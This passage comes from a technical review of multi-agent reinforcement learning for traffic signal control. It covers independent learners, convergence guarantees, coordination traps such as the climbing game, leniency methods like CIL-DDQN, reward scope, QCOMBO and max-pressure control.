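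These two numbers contain no data from other agents, so a strictly independent learner can use them as long as all agents start training together and follow the same exploration schedule. They give little information, however, if one neighbour learns much faster than another or if training restarts at one intersection.

MA2C, the actor-critic method of Chu and colleagues, uses a more direct fingerprint, the neighbours' phase probabilities from the previous step, but this requires a communication link between intersections. In the example, the downstream agent would receive the number 0.3 itself. The method uses the previous step because agents would otherwise have to wait for each other's current probabilities before calculating their own. Chu and colleagues argue that little is lost because traffic hardly changes in five seconds.

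### Smaller updates and taking turns

Actor-critic methods such as A2C and PPO avoid stale records by learning from new experience and then discarding it. The A2C agents of Chu and colleagues collected 120 decisions, or ten minutes of traffic, before each update. All policies stayed fixed during those ten minutes, so each batch recorded the neighbours' behaviour under a single set of policies.

Some of the problem remains, because the critic learned its values under the previous policies. Chu and colleagues note that this mismatch is small when each update changes the policies only a little, but that small updates slow down training. PPO limits the size of each update, and *Combat Urban Congestion via Collaboration* (2023) gives stability among changing agents as one reason for choosing it. This approach doesn't require agents to share information, but PPO needs a large amount of new experience.

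Agents can also take turns learning. *MA2QL* (2022) describes a method in which one agent updates its Q-function while the others keep their policies fixed. The updating agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning applies again. If every agent gets close enough to its optimal values in each turn, the joint policy reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A replay memory works with this method only if it contains no data from earlier turns.

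Agents that take turns learning need a timetable but no data about each other's traffic. However, the guarantee assumes that they all see the full state and receive the same reward. Taking turns is also slow in a large network. With 25 signals, each would learn for only 4% of the training time.

*Combat Urban Congestion via Collaboration* uses a faster compromise with two kinds of agent, one for signals and one for the speed of vehicle platoons. One kind learns while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. This removes the instability between signals and platoons, but not between neighbouring signals, which still learn at the same time.

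### What theory guarantees

Independent Q-learning goes back to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan, which compared learners that shared information with learners that did not. The paper was experimental and gave no convergence proof. Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the distinction that Wei and colleagues use in their survey, between independent learners and joint-action learners, which also observe what the others chose. They studied repeated games with a single state in which all agents receive the same payoff. In these games, independent learners settle on an equilibrium if the learning rate shrinks, every agent keeps trying all its actions, and exploration fades out gradually, but that equilibrium may not be the best one available.

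Traffic has many states, and later work covers that case under other conditions. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Arslan and Yüksel that divides training into exploration phases. The steps are:

1. During a phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from some random exploration, and learns Q-values against the fixed policies of the others.
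2. At the end of the phase, each agent checks whether a better policy is available given what it has learned.
3. If there is one, the agent switches to it with some probability and otherwise keeps the old policy.

The third step, called inertia, matters because two agents that always react at the same moment can keep switching in response to each other forever. If only one switches, the other can respond to the new situation.

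The guarantee holds in weakly acyclic games, where agents starting from any joint policy can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time to their best replies. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) bounds the chance of reaching an equilibrium by considering the longest path of such switches that could be needed. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the approach to continuous states and, under further assumptions, calculates the probability of ending at each equilibrium. A later asynchronous version gives each agent its own schedule of phases and still guarantees convergence.

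Ordinary independent learners in traffic do not work like this, since they all update continuously. For simultaneous updates, the main positive results concern policy-gradient methods in Markov potential games. A game belongs to this class if a single function Φ tracks every agent's gains. Whenever agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ and the others stay fixed, its expected return V changes by exactly as much as Φ does:

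Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Every agent that improves its own return therefore also raises Φ, and if all agents take small enough steps, their simultaneous updates do not undo each other. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) summarises several proofs that independent policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) notes that this convergence can be very slow, and proves that a faster method, independent natural policy gradient, also converges when the step size is small. However, *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) notes that policy-gradient methods face much greater difficulties in general Markov games.

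Whether traffic meets these conditions depends first on the reward. If every agent receives the network's total queue as its reward, Φ is their shared expected return, and the network is a potential game. If each agent counts only its own queue, such a function may not exist. A signal that releases its cars sooner raises its own return and may lower its neighbour's.

The proofs also generally assume that agents base their choices on the full state. An agent that observes only its own lanes can't do this, even if its reward is network-wide, so independent learners at real signals have no general guarantee.

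Sharing information does not automatically restore a guarantee of convergence. In Nash-Q learning, each agent estimates every agent's rewards for every combination of actions, and computes an equilibrium of the resulting game at each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives two conditions for convergence. Every such game that arises in training must have either a joint action that is best for all agents or a type of equilibrium called a saddle point, and the agents must consistently use that point in their updates. When there are several equilibria, agents may pick different ones and fail to converge.

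### Do independent learners in traffic fail to converge?

Traffic papers often treat the missing convergence guarantee as a known failure to converge. *Communication Strategy on Macro-and-Micro Traffic State in Cooperative Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves independent learners out of its review of related work because of "convergence problems due to the non-stationary issue". Elsewhere it attributes the failure to agents that maximise their own rewards and ignore the effect on others, which is a separate problem that would exist even if all the neighbours had fixed policies. *Network-wide traffic signal control optimization using a multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* cites earlier findings that agents without communication or coordination usually take much longer to learn or do not converge.

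Foerster and colleagues say that independent Q-learning has no convergence guarantee but often works well in practice. Wei and colleagues report that independent agents without communication have done well on simple main roads, where they formed several small green waves.

The clearest failure is in Chu and colleagues' experiments, where independent deep Q-learners learned nothing useful on a 5×5 grid or in Monaco. But their IA2C agents, whose neighbours also kept learning, converged on both networks. On the grid, Q-learning with a linear function in place of the neural network did as well as MA2C in training, though much worse in the final evaluation. Neighbours changed in all of these runs, so this cannot fully explain why one method failed. Chu and colleagues suggest that the deep network overfitted to partial observations. The small replay memory of 1,000 records may also have contributed,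 given the StarCraft results without replay.

Other deep Q-learners, including those in the RESCO tests, also had neighbours whose policies were changing, and they converged. Zhang and colleagues trained independent learners with double deep Q-learning, a variant that reduces overestimated values, and the large replay memory described above. Average travel times were 332 seconds in Jinan, 266 in Hangzhou and 361 on a synthetic 4×4 grid, compared with 812, 705 and 870 under a fixed plan. These agents were not strictly independent, because their reward included their neighbours' queues, but that reward does not stop the neighbours' policies from changing.

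CIL-DDQN, which adds the decaying weights, cut travel time by a further 23% in Jinan, 1% in Hangzhou and 31% on the synthetic grid. The small gain in Hangzhou is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that neighbours matter less in light traffic. However, the method also adds leniency, which makes agents discount bad results early in training, and the study does not test the weights and leniency separately. Changing the decay rate in Jinan hardly affected the results, apart from slight oscillations at the fastest rate.

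Alegre and colleagues come closest to comparing the different causes. They trained 16 independent Q-learners on a 4×4 grid and switched between two traffic patterns every 20,000 time steps. Total traffic was the same in both patterns, but in one it was equal in both directions, and in the other the west–east roads carried three times as much as the north–south roads. By about step 10,000, total waiting time had fallen to around 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 under a fixed plan.

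When the traffic pattern first changed, waiting time rose sharply. Agents that measured both the queue and the approaching cars recovered quickly and had no further trouble when the pattern returned. Agents that measured only the queue had to relearn even patterns they had already experienced. When the queue was measured in 4 levels instead of 10, waiting time after a change was up to three times as high. By comparison, the other learning agents "seemed to be a minor obstacle".

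That last remark is based on runs in which all 16 agents were learning, and the study did not isolate the effect. In one experiment, Alegre and colleagues stopped learning for every agent when the traffic pattern changed. This shows what happens when agents cannot adapt to new demand, but not how a neighbour's learning affects an agent.

The road layout probably helped too. All streets in the grid were one-way, running south or east, so the signal in the north-west corner received no traffic from any other learner. Once its policy settled, arrivals at the next signals could settle, and so on across the grid. A signal could affect the one upstream only if its queue grew long enough to block that intersection. On two-way streets, neighbouring signals affect each other continuously. Alegre and colleagues expect the effect of neighbours' learning to be more visible in more complex networks.

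A direct test would train one agent while its neighbours keep fixed policies, then train the same agent again while the neighbours learn too. The difference in final delay and training time would measure the harm done by changing neighbours. The fixed policies would need to be well trained, since otherwise the test would mostly measure the effect of poor control at neighbouring signals. No traffic study appears to have done this.

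The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who ran the same agents with and without weights that adjust for outdated records. On a 2×2 grid with steady traffic, the weights cut average travel time from 145.9 to 143.9 seconds, or 1.4%. The standard deviation over the last 20 training results fell by 52%, from 1.62 to 0.78 seconds. With changing traffic, the reductions were 1.0% and 25%. This is only indirect evidence about independent learners, because the agents also exchanged observations and rewards with their neighbours, and the weights respond to the agent's own policy changes. In this small network, outdated records made the results less steady but added only about two seconds to the average trip.

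## Better joint choices that independent learners miss

A traffic network can run worse than it needs to even after every agent has stopped changing its policy. Each agent may have found the best response to its neighbours, while a better arrangement exists that requires two or more signals to change together. An independent learner tries changes only at its own intersection, so it judges its part in such an arrangement by what happens when it changes alone.

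### Two signals on the same street

Bazzan (2005), in *A Distributed Approach for Coordination of Traffic Signal Agents*, describes a simple case. Two neighbouring signals on a main road each choose between a plan that gives westbound traffic a green wave and one that favours eastbound traffic. When most vehicles are heading west, each agent receives the following payoff:

| | Neighbour favours west | Neighbour favours east |
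|---|---|---|
| Agent favours west | 2 | 0 |
| Agent favours east | 0 | 1 |

West–west and east–east are both Nash equilibria, because an agent that switches alone drops to 0. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium gives at least one agent more and no agent less. Only west–west meets this condition. It requires no sacrifice from either agent, so selfish rewards are not the cause if the agents end up at east–east.

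The equilibrium they reach depends on what each agent sees its neighbour do. If the neighbour favours west with probability p, favouring west gives an average reward of 2p and favouring east gives 1 − p, so west is the better choice when p is above one third. Two untrained agents that choose at random have p = 0.5 and will learn to favour west.

Now suppose the agents learned in the morning, when most traffic went east and the payoffs for the two directions were reversed. In the afternoon most traffic goes west, but both agents still favour east except when they explore. With 10% random choices, each picks west 5% of the time. Choosing west is then worth 0.1 on average and choosing east 0.95. Each agent estimates these values correctly and stays with east, although the two would double their payoff by switching together.

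Bazzan simulated a street of ten signals whose agents knew only their own payoffs, and repeated each experiment at least 30 times. Agents that updated their choices every five to ten periods on average usually agreed on the better direction. With updates about every third period, the results varied widely, and in many runs the street never reached a stable state. Bazzan explains that an agent that learns before it has enough experience can pick the wrong plan and may take a long time to correct it unless a traffic manager steps in. Because the payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 were assumptions, the simulations show how agents can fail to agree but don't measure how much time drivers lose.

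### The two-step game

In the study that introduced CIL-DDQN, the independent learner with decaying replay weights, Zhang and colleagues explain the problem with a game from Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*. Two agents receive the same reward. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games they will play next, and agent 2's action has no effect. In the second step, both choose A or B. The first game pays 7 whatever they do. The second game pays as follows:

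| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to enter the second game and both choose B, which gives a reward of 8. Rashid and colleagues trained independent Q-learners on this task for 5,000 episodes, with every action chosen at random. When agent 1's partner acts at random in the second game, A is worth (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 to agent 1 and B is worth (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The trained network's estimates matched these values to two decimal places. At the first step, with γ = 0.99, its estimates were 6.96 for the first game and 4.47 for the second. Agent 1 therefore always chose the first game, and the pair received 7 instead of 8.

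The figure of 4.5 is correct if agent 2 acts at random, but agent 2 had also learned that B is much better than A. If it had acted on that, agent 1 would have received 8 in the second game. The result is not a Nash equilibrium with these payoffs, because agent 1 could gain by changing its own choice, though Zhang and colleagues call it a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-optimal. The 7 would be an equilibrium outcome only if agent 2 preferred A in the second game, in which case agent 1 could get at most 1 there.

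This matters for traffic because most studies reduce exploration during training. If agent 2 chooses B with probability p, the second game is worth 1 + 7p to agent 1, which exceeds 7 when p is above 6/7, or about 86%. An agent that prefers B reaches that level once its exploration rate falls below about 29%. Agent 1 can then discover the payoff of 8 if it still tries the second game occasionally and old records do not outweigh the new ones.

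### Traps that remain when exploration fades

The climbing game, which goes back to Claus and Boutilier, is harder. Again both agents receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) follows two independent learners through it.

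1. While both choose at random, A and B look terrible because of the −30s. C has the highest average for both agents, 1.7 for agent 1 and 3.7 for agent 2, so both move to C.
2. With agent 2 mostly choosing C, agent 1 gets 6 from B and only 5 from C. It moves to B.
3. Agent 2 now gets 7 from B and 6 from C, so it moves to B as well.

The agents stop there. If both chose A, the reward would be 11, but an agent that tries A alone usually gets −30. A would look better than B only if the other agent chose A almost half the time, and less exploration makes that even less likely. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The agents settle on an inferior equilibrium because its actions give higher average rewards when the partner may do anything.

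Adding options can be enough to create the trap. In an example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents receive 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and nothing otherwise. A is the better choice for an agent if its partner picks A at least 40% of the time. With two options, a random partner picks A half the time, so both agents learn to choose it. With three, the partner picks A only a third of the time, and both learn to avoid it. Signals usually have four to eight phases, so a neighbour that explores at random rarely picks the matching one, and a green wave along ten signals needs more than one match.

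Another difficulty arises when two equilibria are equally good, because each agent may pick a different one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this miscoordination. Two signals might work equally well together with a 60-second or an 80-second cycle, but badly if one uses each. Expecting the partner to choose the best action does not help, since both cycles look equally good. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses Friend Q-learning, in which agents learn the value of every joint action and expect their partners to pick the best one. In single-state games, a simple table-based version is guaranteed to reach the Pareto-optimal equilibrium if there is only one, but not if there are several.

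Sharing information in training solves only part of the problem. Rashid and colleagues also tried fitting the sum of the two agents' estimates to the common reward, but no such sum can match payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8. This method estimated the value of both agents choosing B at 6.51 and also ended up with a payoff of 7.

Their own method, QMIX, combines the estimates with a neural network whose output never falls when one agent's estimate rises. It valued the joint choice at 8.00 and received the reward of 8. But QMIX cannot exactly represent payoffs where an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment, as it does for Bazzan's two signals. Researchers are still working on this limitation, for example in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

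### Leniency

Agents can avoid some of these traps without exchanging messages. Early in training, a bad result often comes from the partner's exploration rather than the agent's own action. A lenient learner therefore gives bad results less weight at first and more later.

Hysteretic Q-learning, a related method, uses two learning rates. A larger one applies when a result is better than expected, and a smaller one when it is worse. Palmer and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed LDQN, in which the agent ignores some bad results altogether. The probability of ignoring one is

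l(s, a) = 1 − e^(−K × T(s, a))

where K is a constant and T(s, a) is a "temperature" that starts high and falls each time the agent takes action a in a situation like s. The agent therefore becomes strict about familiar situations while it remains optimistic about new ones. Amato notes that this can work better than hysteretic learning, at the price of storing and updating all the temperatures. Palmer and Bloembergen tested both approaches on a task in which agents have to transport an object together. Hysteretic learners did well when rewards were predictable, but when they were partly random, LDQN was more likely to find the best joint policy.

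CIL-DDQN is simpler. It has a single leniency value l, which is the same for all situations and phases and falls steadily during training. Let δ be the gap between the better-informed estimate and the old one, as in ordinary Q-learning, and e the weight that shrinks as a record gets older. The program replaces δ with

δ̂ = e × δ, if δ > 0

δ̂ = (1 − l) × e × δ, if δ ≤ 0

and trains the network to reduce the average of δ̂². Zhang and colleagues start with l = 0.5. A bad surprise then has half the usual error, and because the loss squares the error, it pulls the estimate down with only a quarter of the usual force.

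The second game shows what that achieves. Ignoring the age weight, agent 1's estimate Q for choosing B settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

p × (8 − Q) = (1 − p) × (1 − l)² × (Q − 1)

With a random partner (p = 0.5) and no leniency, Q is 4.5. With l = 0.5 it rises to 6.6, still below the safe 7. But the second game now becomes the better choice once the partner picks B more than 60% of the time, compared with 86% for an ordinary learner. Complete leniency would give 8. Zhang and colleagues use that extreme case to explain the method, and report that the trained CIL-DDQN agents also learned to aim for the 8.

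Leniency can lead an agent to choose a worse phase when results depend on chance. Suppose one phase leaves either 5 or 17 cars waiting, depending on random arrivals, and another always leaves 10. The first leaves 11 on average, but a lenient agent with l = 0.5 estimates 7.4 and prefers it. The agent cannot tell whether a short queue came from a gap in traffic or from a neighbour's cooperation.

For this reason, leniency has to end. In Zhang and colleagues' settings, it falls to zero over 800,000 decisions, while exploration declines over 360,000. At 360 decisions per simulated hour, that is about 2,200 and 1,000 hours of traffic. Other rates of decline made little difference in their Jinan test. Once leniency has ended, it cannot help agents that get stuck later, such as the signals that still favour eastbound traffic in the afternoon.

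### Results in Jinan, Hangzhou and on a synthetic grid

Zhang and colleagues tested CIL-DDQN in the CityFlow simulator on 12 intersections in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and a synthetic 4×4 grid. They mainly compared it with plain independent double DQN, which has the same network, observations and rewards but no leniency or age weights. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

| Method | Jinan | Hangzhou | 4×4 grid |
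|---|---|---|---|
| CIL-DDQN | 255 | 264 | 250 |
| Plain independent double DQN | 332 | 266 | 361 |
| CoLight | 294 | 284 | 563 |
| MA2C | 433 | 321 | 488 |
| LDQN | 569 | 515 | 712 |
| Fixed-time plan | 812 | 705 | 870 |

CIL-DDQN was fastest in every test. On the grid, 10,251 vehicles completed their trips within the hour under CIL-DDQN, compared with 9,107 for the plain learners and 6,908 for CoLight. In Jinan, the average queue per lane was 0.84 vehicles for CIL-DDQN and 1.76 for the plain learners. In Hangzhou, both kinds of independent learner got the same number of vehicles through.

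The vehicle counts fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that neighbours matter less in light traffic. Every five minutes, about 936 vehicles entered the grid, about 525 entered the Jinan network, and at most 333 entered the Hangzhou network. The gain over plain learners was largest on the grid, where traffic was heaviest. But the three networks also differ in layout and in the routes vehicles take. Running one network at several traffic volumes would separate the effect of volume from the effects of layout and routes.

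LDQN, the older lenient method, failed to converge and did worst of the learning methods. Its travel times were 71% to 97% longer than those of plain independent learners, though still shorter than under the fixed plan. So a poor version of leniency can give worse results than no leniency.

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier methods of this kind assume small games in which all agents share one goal. The temperature settings in this test may also have contributed. With them, LDQN at first ignored about 86% of bad results for each combination of situation and phase, and it became stricter only as that combination recurred. Traffic situations vary widely and many are rare, so the agent may have stayed optimistic about phases that had done well only by luck. The study does not test this explanation.

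Each agent's reward averaged the queues at its own and the adjacent intersections, so the results are limited evidence about strict independence. According to the formula in the paper, each agent's input contained only its own phase and the vehicles approaching on its own lanes. The plain learners had the same reward, so it cannot explain the gap between them and CIL-DDQN, but rewards that covered a wider area made both slower in a further test.

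It does complicate the comparison with CoLight, whose agents exchange learned messages but count only their own queues. CoLight did worse than CIL-DDQN on all three networks and worse than the plain learners on two, but the reward or the tuning may explain this as much as the messages do. Zhang and colleagues ran the competing methods from their published code, apparently without adjusting them to each network. One method, a simple rule that switches the light when enough vehicles are waiting, took 1,459 seconds in Jinan, far more than the fixed plan, which suggests that at least some of the competing methods ran well below their best.

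The travel times do not prove that the plain learners were stuck in an inferior equilibrium either. CIL-DDQN also handles outdated records differently, so its agents may simply have learned more reliably. One test would be to give plain learners the finished CIL-DDQN policies and let them continue training. If travel time in Jinan stayed near 255 seconds, the better joint policy was stable and the plain learners had failed to find it. If travel time rose back towards 332 seconds, plain learners could not have kept that policy even if they had found it.

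Later work has combined optimism with shared information. *FGLight* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a hysteretic update, which treats better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results differently, but its agents also observe traffic at neighbouring intersections and give more weight to the most important ones. An upper layer selects a strategy for several steps at a time, and its reward includes travel times in the neighbourhood. The method outperformed its competitors on synthetic and real road networks, but unlike CIL-DDQN, it needs communication between intersections while it is running.

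## Whose delay each agent is rewarded for reducing

In Bazzan's example, both signals do best when they favour the same direction, so there is no trade-off between them. Often, though, one signal can shorten its own queue only by lengthening another's. The behaviour its agent learns then depends on which signals' queues the reward includes.

### A signal that counts only its own queue

*Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Zha, 2019) describes a main road with two signals 400 metres apart. The main road carries about 700 vehicles an hour, the side street at the left signal carries 10, and the side street at the right signal carries about 600. An agent at the left signal that is rewarded only for shortening its own queue will keep the main road green almost all the time. Drivers at the left signal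 will hardly wait, but a steady stream of cars will reach the right signal, where the side street is also busy. The network would do better if the left signal sometimes held back main-road traffic.

Better detectors would not fix this. Even if the left agent could see every queue in the network, a jam at the next signal would not lower its reward until the queue reached back to the left agent's stop line. At 7.5 metres per car, that takes more than 50 cars.

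Suppose instead that the reward counts the queues at both signals, while the agent still sees only its own lanes. The agent can learn to stop the main road at intervals, because this helps on average. But it can't time the stops to suit the queue at the other signal, because it doesn't know how long that queue is. The wider reward removes the loss caused by counting only the agent's own queues, and this doesn't require a data link on the street. Removing the remaining loss, which is caused by missing information, does require one.

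Signals that each maximise their own flow can also worsen traffic across a whole district. In the Monaco simulation of Chu and colleagues, trips completed per second first rose and then fell as more vehicles entered the network. Delays kept growing under greedy control, possibly because outer signals maximised their own flow and jammed the central area.

### A reward that counts the whole network

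The obvious remedy is to give every agent the same reward, the negative of the total queue in the network, so that no agent can gain at the network's expense. But a shared reward makes it hard to separate each agent's effect from the effects of the others, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

An agent rewarded for reducing the whole network's queue can need many more tries to identify the right phase than one rewarded for reducing only its own. Suppose the right phase shortens an agent's own queue by 2 cars on average, while the queue at every intersection fluctuates for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 5 cars. An agent that counts only its own queue needs to try each phase about 50 times to bring the standard error of the comparison down to 1 car. In a network of 25 intersections with independent fluctuations, the total queue has a standard deviation of 25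 cars, so an agent with the global reward needs to try each phase about 1,250 times for the same precision.

An actor-critic method can remove some of this noise if its critic predicts the rest of the network well. Chu and colleagues note that a critic that observes only nearby lanes can't do this, because the global return depends on traffic everywhere. They also note that critics trained on one common reward all learn the value of the whole network rather than the difference their own agent makes.

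COMA, one of the methods in the two-signal study, calculates that difference with a central critic during training. For each agent, it takes the value of the joint choice and subtracts the average value over the phases that agent could have chosen, weighted by its policy, with the other agents' phases unchanged. If the joint choice has a value of −60 and the average is −66, the agent gets a credit of 6, however long the queues are elsewhere.

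### Discounting by distance

Chu and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no central critic. The reward of agent i counts every intersection in the network, but with less weight the further away it is:

r̃ᵢ = Σ_d Σ_{j at distance d} α^d rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the reward at intersection j, distance is the smallest number of roads between two intersections, and α is between 0 and 1. The agent's reward includes only its own intersection when α = 0 and is the global reward when α = 1.

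Suppose an agent's own queue is 10 cars, the queues at distance one add up to 20, and those at distance two add up to 30. With α = 0.75, the value Chu and colleagues used, the agent counts

10 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.75² × 30 = 10 + 15 + 16.9 = 41.9 cars

and its reward is −41.9. A purely local reward would count 10 cars and a global one 60.

With α = 0.75, the reward is much closer to a global reward than to a local one, because a grid has more intersections at distance two than at distance one. The agent in the centre of a 5×5 grid has 4 intersections at distance one, 8 at distance two, 8 at distance three and 4 at distance four. If all queues are equally long, its own queue makes up about 8% of the weighted total, compared with 4% under a global reward, and intersections at least two roads away make up about 70%. A corner agent's own queue makes up about 11%.

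Chu and colleagues' MA2C agents did better with this reward than IA2C agents did with the plain global sum, but the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Three reward scopes compared

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained their method, CIL-DDQN, and plain independent double DQN with each of three rewards: a neighbourhood reward (the average queue at the agent's own and adjacent intersections), a distance-weighted reward like MA2C's, and a global average. In every case, each agent observed only its own lanes. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

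| Learner and reward | Jinan | Hangzhou | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, neighbourhood | 332 | 266 | 361 |
| Plain, distance-weighted | 349 | 286 | 442 |
| Plain, global | 639 | 315 | 749 |
| CIL-DDQN, neighbourhood | 255 | 264 | 250 |
| CIL-DDQN, distance-weighted | 275 | 276 | 259 |
| CIL-DDQN, global | 368 | 295 | 291 |

The neighbourhood reward was best and the global reward worst in all six comparisons. For the plain learners, the global reward nearly doubled travel time in Jinan and more than doubled it on the grid, although both results still beat the fixed-time plan. The distance-weighted reward made travel times 3% to 23% longer than the neighbourhood reward did. The difference between the neighbourhood and global rewards was smallest in Hangzhou, which had the lightest traffic.

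The global reward worsened CIL-DDQN's performance less. On the grid, its travel time rose by 16%, compared with 108% for the plain learners. Its leniency may have helped, since under a global reward many bad results come from other intersections.

The short time horizon probably favoured the narrower rewards. The agents made a decision every 10 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9, so a queue 100 seconds in the future had only 35% of the weight of a queue now. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the figure was 82%. Cars take time to reach distant intersections, so an agent's effect there counts for little in its return, and the global reward adds mostly noise. A longer horizon might narrow the gap.

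Zhang and colleagues also did not test a reward that counts only the agent's own queue, although they call their neighbourhood reward "local". Their results show that an independent learner's reward can be too wide, but not how much the learner loses with the narrowest one.

### QCOMBO

The two-signal example comes from the study that introduced QCOMBO, a method that trains on individual and global rewards at once. Each agent learns an ordinary Q-function from its own observations and reward. During training, a central program also learns a global function Q(s, **a**), which estimates the network's return from the full state and all agents' phases. The global reward is a sum of the individual rewards, weighted by kₙ. These weights are computed with PageRank, a web-page ranking algorithm that here gives more weight to well-connected intersections.

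The total training error has three parts:

L = L(individual) + L(global) + λ × ½ [ Q(s, **a**) − Σₙ kₙ Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ) ]²

The last term penalises any gap between the global estimate and the weighted sum of the agents' estimates, and λ sets its strength. Suppose two agents have weights of 0.5 and estimates of −10 and −40, which gives a weighted sum of −25. If the global estimate for their joint choice is −35, that choice is worse for the network than the agents estimated, so the term pushes both of their estimates down.

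With equal weights, both agents get the same correction, whichever one caused the problem. But the gap should reappear whenever the left signal keeps the main road green for too long, so the left agent's estimate for that choice should fall over many steps.

The global function is used only to evaluate the phases the agents choose, so there is no need to compare all the joint actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

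Zhang, Yang and Zha compared QCOMBO with other methods on two small SUMO networks, the two-signal road and a 2×2 grid with equal traffic from every side. The table shows the final queue length, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Reward it learns from | 2×2 grid, equal traffic | Two signals, unequal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO | own and global | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| COMA | global | 2.1 | 7.7 |
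| VDN (sum of the agents' estimates) | global | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| QMIX | global | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Independent Q-learning | own | 23.9 | 29.8 |
| Independent actor-critic | own | 41.9 | 34.4 |
| Random choice | none | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| Switch every 30 seconds | none | 36.1 | 27.6 |

On the two-signal road, the independent Q-learners left longer queues than random switching. The left signal kept the main road green for long periods, which matched the selfish pattern. QCOMBO and COMA learned to stop main-road traffic occasionally.

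Selfish rewards can't be the whole explanation. In the 2×2 grid, all four agents face the same traffic and should learn the same policy, so an agent has much less to gain by making a neighbour's traffic worse. Independent Q-learning still did about as badly as random choice. The standard deviation across the five runs was 25 cars, about as large as the average, so some runs probably went well and others failed completely. In other studies, independent learners converged on much larger networks, so poor tuning may have contributed here.

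The global reward did not guarantee success either. VDN and QMIX both learned from it, and both left long queues on the two-signal road. VDN switched to the side street too often, and QMIX gave the side street more green time than the main road.

QCOMBO without its last term is independent Q-learning, so the gap between the two is good evidence that a global training signal can help. Policies trained on the 2×2 grid also worked on a 6×6 grid with almost no loss of performance, and sometimes beat a policy trained on the larger grid.

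### Pressure

Another approach has each agent measure pressure, a local quantity that reflects the effect on the next road. Pressure is the queue on the road feeding a movement minus the queue on the road the movement leads into. Suppose a main road with 12 waiting cars leads into a road with a queue of 9, while a side road with 5 waiting cars leads into an empty road. The main road's pressure is 3 and the side road's is 5. A rule based only on incoming queues gives green to the main road, whereas a pressure rule gives it to the side road, where the cars have an empty road ahead.

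Max-pressure control applies this rule at every decision. It grew out of work on radio networks by Tassiulas and Ephremides, who needed to decide which data packets to send next. Levin (2023), in *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, reviews how researchers carried it over to roads. In the version that Varaiya published in 2013, the pressure of the movement from road i to road j is

wᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − Σₖ pⱼₖ xⱼₖ

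where xᵢⱼ is the number of vehicles on road i that will turn into road j, and pⱼₖ is the average share of vehicles on road j that go on to road k. The count includes moving vehicles as well as stopped ones. The controller multiplies each pressure by the number of vehicles that the movement can let through per step, adds up the results for each phase, and chooses the phase with the largest total. If the main road in the example had two lanes and the side road one, the totals would be 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 1 = 5, and the main road would get the green.

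A simpler version, from *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), compares the total number of vehicles on each road and does not need the turning shares. It assumes that all vehicles on a road get a green light at the same time, which is wrong where there are separate turning lanes.

### The max-pressure guarantee

Varaiya proved that max-pressure control keeps the queues in a network stable whenever any signal control could. Stable means that the average number of vehicles in the network stays below some fixed limit, so over time vehicles leave as fast as they enter. For example, if an intersection has two conflicting movements that can each pass 1,800 vehicles an hour, no controller can serve a combined demand above 1,800. Max-pressure can serve any demand below that, without knowing the demand in advance.

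The proof tracks the sum of the squared queues. Moving one car from a queue of 12 to a queue of 9 changes 144 + 81 = 225 into 121 + 100 = 221, a drop of 4. Moving a car from a queue of 5 to an empty road changes 25 into 16 + 1 = 17, a drop of 8. In general, the drop is 2 less than twice the pressure. Choosing the highest pressure therefore comes close to reducing this sum as fast as possible.

If some plan with the right green times could serve the demand, it would reduce the sum, on average, once the queues were long enough. Max-pressure always picks the phase with the most weighted pressure, so it does at least as well, and the queues can't grow forever.

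The proof makes several assumptions:

- Roads have unlimited room for queues.
- Average demand and turning shares do not change over time, and drivers do not change their routes in response to the signals.
- Switching phases usually costs no time.
- Demand is strictly below the most that any control could serve.

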